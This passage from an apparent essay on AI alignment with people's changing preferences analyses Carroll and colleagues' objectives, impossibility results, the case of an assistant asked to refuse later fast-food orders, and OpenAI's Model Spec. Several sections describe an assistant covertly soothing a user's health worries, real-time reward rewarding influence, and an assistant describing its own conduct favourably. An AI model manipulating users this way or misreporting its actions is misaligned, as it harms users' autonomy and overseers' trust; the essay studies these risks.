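Carroll and colleagues also imagine a combined problem in which the system starts at random with either Bob or Diana, and they argue that any objective must go wrong in one of the two cases. This claim is too strong as stated, because the combined problem could label the two cases, and an objective could then use natural Bob's scores for one and energized Diana's for the other. They acknowledge that designers can write such special rules for simple examples. But a social media platform can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each.

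A designer could instead model whatever makes the cases different, such as whether the influence works through false beliefs, and the two models would no longer match. But the designer would have to decide that false beliefs matter and how much, and so would make the normative choice when describing the problem.

One could also reject the usual verdict on Diana. Carroll and colleagues themselves consider the nudge hard to assess, because it may be paternalistic. Someone who would leave her alone can apply the same rule to both cases and side with the self who would exist without the system.

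That rule is harder to accept in other cases with the same structure. A patient might refuse medication while delusional but, once it has worked, want to keep receiving it even at times when he would refuse it, and relapse whenever he stops. If his selves assign the same values as Bob's, following the rule means withholding the medicine. A single pair of matching cases that deserve different answers would show that structure alone is not enough to decide them.

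### What the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that failures exist. For each of the eight objectives they compare, there is at least one small example in which the system influences someone undesirably or acts too cautiously. They conclude that a straightforward solution may not exist.

An impossibility theorem would have to cover every objective that meets some stated conditions. The difference lies in what each result is about:

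existence proofs: for each of U₁, U₂, …, U₈, there is a problem in which it fails

impossibility theorem: for every U that meets conditions C, there is a problem in which it fails

The eight don't include Pettigrew's weighted averages, for example, and nothing in the examples implies that a ninth objective must fail.

The eight failures also differ in severity. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for each objective in five examples and judged them by their own standards. Six objectives led to clearly undesirable behaviour in at least one example. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never did, so the objection to those two is that they would withhold help.

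The best-known impossibility theorem about combining preferences is Kenneth Arrow's, which concerns groups of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions that, except in the simplest cases, no procedure can meet together. Each has a natural counterpart for a person's selves:

| Arrow's condition | Counterpart for selves | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
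| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever the selves want | One that applies only when the selves agree |
| Weak Pareto | If every self prefers one policy to another, so does the rule | Real-time reward, which can influence someone against every self's wishes |
| Non-dictatorship | No single self's strict preferences always prevail | Initial reward |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Only the selves' views of two policies affect how the rule compares them | ParetoUD, which also compares both with inaction |

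An Arrow-style theorem for changing people would have to do more than replace voters with selves, though. Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of coherent rankings is possible, but adding up rewards rules some out. Bob's selves care only about how many times the system shows the content, so neither can prefer an exposure at the first step to one at the second. Reward functions also provide numbers, not just rankings, and a weighted average can use those numbers if the selves share a scale. Finally, a policy helps determine which selves will exist, whereas Arrow's voters are fixed in advance.

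*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem within one person, treating that person's preferences as the product of many patterns of social approval and disapproval. It argues that the result is much less shocking there, because everyone knows that people aren't always rational. That observation may be enough for describing people, but a designer would still have to decide which of the theorem's conditions an assistant should give up.

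### Formal results on changing and conflicting preferences

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, come closer to the problem of changing selves by modelling a planner whose decisions alter what the members of a group want. They prove that the planner's reward function meets four conditions exactly when it ranks the options at each moment by the sum of the members' present utilities. The conditions include respecting unanimous preferences and treating all members alike.

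This is a representation theorem, which identifies the rule that fits the conditions rather than proving that no rule does. It can't establish which moment should count, because the model always scores each decision by everyone's utilities at that moment. With only one person, this amounts to real-time reward.

The conditions determine how the planner ranks options at each moment, but not the size of the differences between them. If we reduce influenced Bob's 100 to 11 and leave the other numbers unchanged, each Bob still ranks his options in the same order, so the conditions still hold. But over H steps, converting Bob now scores −100 + 11(H − 1), compared with 10H for leaving him alone. Conversion therefore scores higher only if H is at least 112, whereas with the original numbers it scored higher from H = 3.

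In *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, Parkes and Procaccia apply to policies the condition that a group shouldn't choose an option if all its members currently prefer another. Kulkarni and Neth also question this condition, because an unpopular option may lead to a much better future. This is a good defence of a tutor whose student dislikes today's exercise, but it would equally excuse converting Bob.

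*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves an impossibility theorem about objectives that discount the future at different rates. In its example, someone chooses each day between play and work. Play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day's delay, while work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth.

| Plan | Total value |
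|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The person's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same calculation gives the same answer every day, so they play forever and get the worst result.

Pitis considers rules for combining such objectives that satisfy these conditions:

- The combined preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty.
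- A plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
- The rule works for any set of objectives, and each one makes some difference.

No rule for combining objectives with different discount rates meets all of these conditions if rewards depend only on the present state and action. When one objective is indifferent between two policies, the other alone decides, so the combination must discount at the deciding objective's rate. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the combination would need two different rates, which is impossible.

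The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing again before starting work then scores 2.68, while starting work at once scores 2.70, so the agent works. As in Carroll and colleagues' conversion, adding history to the state produces an ordinary problem. This doesn't settle how to set the combined discount rate, which Pitis calls a normative question and leaves open.

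This result doesn't prove that a designer must favour one of Bob's selves. Its objectives have different discount rates and never change, whereas Bob's selves want different things and the system can create one of them. The impossibility also disappears if all the objectives have the same discount rate.

Pitis discusses a closer result, first-period dictatorship. If a plan must remain best as time passes, then under mild conditions the preferences at the start determine everything that follows. But the "dictator" could be a benevolent planner who takes every later self into account, and a designer can also relax the consistency requirement.

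Pitis proposes gradually reducing the influence of earlier preferences. In one version of the example, the person slowly comes to prefer occasional play. If the first day's preferences keep full control, the resulting plan is worth 3.200 by those preferences. If each step instead gives 90% of the weight to inherited preferences and 10% to current ones, the later preferences eventually prevail, and the plan is worth 3.105 by the first day's preferences, only about 3% less. However, someone has to choose the 90% weight.

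### How much the argument establishes

The argument doesn't establish that every objective favours one self. Initial and final reward each favour one self, but an average can give weight to every self, and ParetoUD gives each self a veto. When Taylor is stuck between two careers, every self prefers either career to staying stuck, so a system can help without favouring any one self.

The weaker claim that every objective favours some weighting or default is easier to defend. ParetoUD favours inaction. An average that counts every moment equally favours whichever self lasts longest. Tossing a coin between the two Bobs' best policies gives them equal chances, which is also a weighting. Pitis cites results showing that, over an endless future, no rule can both treat every generation equally and accept every change that benefits some generation and harms none.

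This doesn't make all choices equally arbitrary. Maximizing real-time reward can require influence that every self ranks below inaction, so a designer can criticize that objective without favouring any one self. The fourth step also covers only what the formal problem contains. Outside the model, it matters whether Bob was deceived and whether Diana signed up for a trainer who would push her.

Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of which self counts. A doctor who treats the delusional patient and a platform that converts Bob both act against what the person currently wants, and both can cite the later self's approval, but the doctor can also point to the delusion that the medicine removed.

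## How a designer can choose among imperfect objectives

Facts of this kind also matter in the case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food and, some weeks afterwards, asks it to order fast food. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define optimal behaviour toward people whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make trade-offs that people find acceptable. A designer aiming for that could work through five questions:

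1. Do the plausible objectives disagree about what to do?
2. What caused the person's change of mind?
3. Did the person say in advance what should count as a change of mind?
4. How much can the system influence the person?
5. How bad is each possible mistake, and how easily can the person undo it?

If the objectives agree, the designer can usually skip the other questions.

### Which objectives would place the order?

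Suppose Alice's order has three possible explanations. She may have a craving that will pass by morning, the assistant may have soothed away her worries about her health, or her doctor may have withdrawn the diagnosis.

| Objective | Passing craving | Assistant soothed her | Doctor withdrew the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Myopic reward | Order | Order | Order |
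| Real-time reward | Order | Order | Order |
| Final reward | Refuse | Order | Order |
| Natural-shift reward | Order | Refuse | Order |
| Constrained real-time reward | Order | Never happens, because the constraint forbids the soothing | Order |
| ParetoUD | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The table assumes that one meal won't change Alice's evaluations, that the craving will have passed before the final Alice judges the order, and that doing nothing means not placing the order. Under ParetoUD, the original Alice vetoes the order because she rates it below doing nothing. The table omits privileged reward and weighted averages because their results depend entirely on the judge or weights that the designer picks.

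It also covers only tonight's decision. Myopic and real-time reward give the same answers here, but an assistant that planned weeks ahead under real-time reward could have had a reason to soothe Alice in the first place.

Many people would want the assistant to refuse in the first two cases and order in the third, but no row has that pattern. A designer could produce it by having the assistant order only when final reward and natural-shift reward both favour ordering. However, it's easy to fit a rule to three cases, and this one would still push Derek into poetry, because both objectives favour that too.

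### What Alice's assistant should find out

The cause of the change matters most when the assistant may be responsible. Someone other than the assistant should check its conversation log to see whether it spent weeks playing down Alice's health risks, because an assistant that has learned to soothe Alice may also have learned to describe its own conduct favourably.

In Kanwal and Tran's layered account of preferences, an immediate want can conflict with a deeper goal. Alice may crave a burger and still want to get well. If so, she hasn't changed her mind about her health, and the assistant can treat her burger order as the kind of lapse she wanted help with.

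Alice asked the assistant to refuse *any* later request, which suggests that she expected to ask and wanted it to keep refusing. She didn't say when it could stop, but she did say that her reason was her health. That reason no longer applies if her doctor has withdrawn the diagnosis, but it still applies if she has a craving or feels less worried about an illness she still has.

The more power the assistant has over Alice, the less her new instruction shows about what she would think without it. If the assistant only places orders, it probably had little to do with her change of mind. If she talks to it every evening and gets most of her health information from it, her new view is weaker evidence.

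In this case, the answers support a set of decisions that no single objective produced. The assistant should place the order if the doctor has withdrawn the diagnosis and refuse if Alice has a craving. If the assistant soothed her worries, it should refuse and tell her plainly that her health risks haven't changed.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

The assistant often won't know which explanation is right, but it can still compare the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that it should follow Alice's new instruction. Suppose that wrongly ordering one meal costs 2 and that wrongly refusing costs 3, because it overrides Alice, although she can still order from another app. Suppose also that asking her costs 0.5 and always reveals the right answer. The expected costs are:

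ordering: 2(1 − p)

refusing: 3p

asking: 0.5

Asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 17% and 75%. Now suppose Alice wants to cancel a course of medical treatment, and cancelling it wrongly would mean a loss of 200 because she couldn't restart it. The assistant should then cancel without asking only if p is above 99.75%.

A designer can use this method without first deciding which objective is right, because p can include doubts about the objective as well as the facts. The method's weak point is that it measures harm to one Alice and frustration for another on the same scale. A designer who thinks overriding someone's present wishes is a grave wrong might replace the 3 with 300, and the assistant would then almost never refuse without asking.

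The assumption that asking reveals the right answer is also doubtful. If the assistant has soothed Alice's worries, she will sincerely confirm the order. Even without such influence, people don't always give the same answer when asked twice.

### Telling a new preference from a new answer

*Moral Change or Noise?*, published in November 2025, measured how often people contradict themselves on a serious moral question. In each comparison, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their past drinking and their time on the waiting list.

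The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that participants wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

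On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who weighed more features or took longer to answer tended to be less consistent, so the inconsistency wasn't simply carelessness.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, which constant random error wouldn't explain. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random.

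This instability made people harder to predict. For participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, trained models had an error rate 5–16% higher than for stable participants, and it rose over time. An AI system that learned their views in the first session would have served them less well by the last session.

At these rates, noise can easily be mistaken for a change of mind. Suppose someone with a settled view gives the opposite of that view 20% of the time. If we ask them twice, they will contradict themselves 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) without having changed their mind. If one person in ten really changed their mind between the two questions, they would make up only about 19% of those who gave two different answers. With an error rate of 6%, they would make up about 47%.

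A single reversal is therefore weak evidence of a new preference, at least for difficult choices about strangers. Alice's order is probably less noisy, since she knows what fast food is like and will eat it herself, but her mood could easily change by morning.

### Safeguards and their costs

A designer can also reduce the number of hard cases that an assistant has to resolve. Each of the following strategies helps with some explanations of Alice's order and not with others:

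| Strategy | Passing craving | Assistant soothed her | Doctor withdrew the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the assistant from discussing her health | No help | Prevents most soothing | No help |
| Train the assistant with a short horizon | No help | Removes the reward for slow soothing | No help |
| Ask Alice for terms in advance | Helps | Helps if the terms exclude the assistant's own advice | Helps if the terms mention her doctor |
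| Wait a day, then ask again | Helps | No help | Delays a reasonable order |
| Compare users with a baseline group | No help | Detects it later, across many users | No help |

Narrowing the assistant's task prevents some disagreements. If it orders groceries but never discusses Alice's health, it can't easily talk her out of her worries, so her future selves will differ less. However, it also can't encourage her through a bad week, which may be the help she most wanted.

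A short horizon helps only against influence that takes longer than the horizon. Training an AI on single conversations wouldn't reward it for soothing a user over ten days, but it also wouldn't reward months of patient support.

Asking about meta-preferences in advance takes little effort. When Alice gives her instruction, the assistant could ask how long it should last, what would justify lifting it, and whether her doctor should confirm. Her instruction would then work like a commitment device, with the conditions for ending it agreed in advance.

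However, the way the assistant asks can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard the equivalent death rate. Alice might set strict terms if the assistant offers to help her keep a promise to herself, and loose ones if it asks for permission to overrule her. The designer should therefore fix the wording in advance instead of letting the assistant choose it. Alice may also fail to anticipate a circumstance that later matters, such as a mistaken diagnosis.

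The assistant could filter out cravings by waiting a day before lifting any standing rule and then asking Alice to confirm. But if she wants a rule lifted for tonight's dinner, waiting a day amounts to refusing.

Asking the same question more than once can also reduce noise. If people give the wrong answer 20% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time. If they give the wrong answer 6% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If Alice is asked three times in one evening, the same craving would probably affect all three answers, and the repetition might also wear her down.

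A randomized comparison with a baseline group would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d standard deviations requires about 15.7/d² people in each group, by a standard formula. That is about 1,570 people per group for a shift of 0.1, and about 13,600 for a shift of 0.034, which eight weeks of covert persuasion produced in the chatbot experiment described earlier.

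A company with millions of users could run such a test. But it would get the results only after the assistant had influenced people, and it couldn't tell from an average whether Alice was one of them.

The designer can also decide not to build the system. The case for this is strongest when mistakes are irreversible, the system has great influence, and nobody can measure that influence. An assistant that discusses Alice's illness every day and can cancel her treatment comes much closer to meeting these conditions than one that orders dinner. But if the designer didn't build it, Alice would lose help she asked for and might turn to a competitor's assistant with fewer safeguards.

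I expect no designer of a food-ordering assistant to need that last option. Agreed terms and a short delay have few drawbacks and address two of the three explanations, while limits on health conversations and a baseline test address the soothing.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for conflicting instructions. The October 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' (OpenAI, 2025). When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one.

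Read literally, this rule favours the present Alice, so the model should order the fast food. She can't bind herself, because any later message from her can undo an earlier one. But a company could bind her if, for example, its diet app included her rule in its own instructions to the model, which would outrank whatever she typed later. The Spec also asks models to respect the intent behind an instruction, which somewhat supports the original Alice. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, however, the model may no longer have access to her original instruction, because the system cuts older text and prioritises what is newest and most relevant.

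OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec deal with present and lasting wishes. They tell GPT (the Spec's current name for the model) to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or "an opportunity to think more deliberately". For example, someone might regret sending an angry email, or realize that a harder choice would better serve their deeper commitments. GPT can point this out, but it shouldn't act on its forecast of what the user will eventually choose as if the user had already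 chosen it.

This implies a version of real-time judgment in which the present self decides after a chance to reflect. It rules out final reward, because a predicted future self has no authority until the person becomes that self. GPT would remind Alice of her instruction and her reason for it, then place the order if she insisted.

The revised Spec also limits what GPT should infer from that order. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), GPT shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Ordering a burger tonight therefore wouldn't cancel Alice's rule for tomorrow. GPT should also state its assumption or ask when a case is unclear or sensitive, or an action is costly. In the Spec's example, an agent that automatically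 pays bills checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

These rules suit a craving or a withdrawn diagnosis better than they suit soothing. The rule about later instructions applies equally whether Alice's doctor or her assistant changed her mind. The 2025 Spec addresses manipulation separately, committing OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. This is one of the firm commitments that Mowshowitz reports haven't changed. It prohibits manipulation but doesn't establish which Alice the model should obey if manipulation has already happened.

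OpenAI has a principled reason for siding with the present user. Its *our approach to the model spec* says the company values autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality very broadly. The new Spec also makes human agency one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But it could support either Alice, since making a binding plan is also a way of acting for oneself.

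Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email case is fairly easy, because a reminder is a minor imposition and the sender hasn't asked for anything more. Alice has already reflected and explicitly asked the assistant to ignore her later requests.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude, its constitution, emphasizes character and virtue. That emphasis leaves more to the model's judgment and doesn't in itself imply which moment's preferences to optimize. A conscientious friend might refuse to order the food because Alice had earlier asked them to refuse, or order it because she is an adult who has changed her mind.

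There is some evidence about how well OpenAI's models follow their rules in general. OpenAI tested them against the whole Spec and reported these compliance rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

These tests predate the October 2026 revision, and the overall rates don't show how the models handle conflicts between present and lasting wishes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledged its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

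A developer could test the timing rules by giving a model Alice's instruction, adding several weeks of conversation and then having her order fast food. In some conversations her doctor would withdraw the diagnosis, in others the model would have soothed her worries, and in the rest she would give no reason. If the model responded the same way every time, it would be following her latest message regardless of why she changed her mind.
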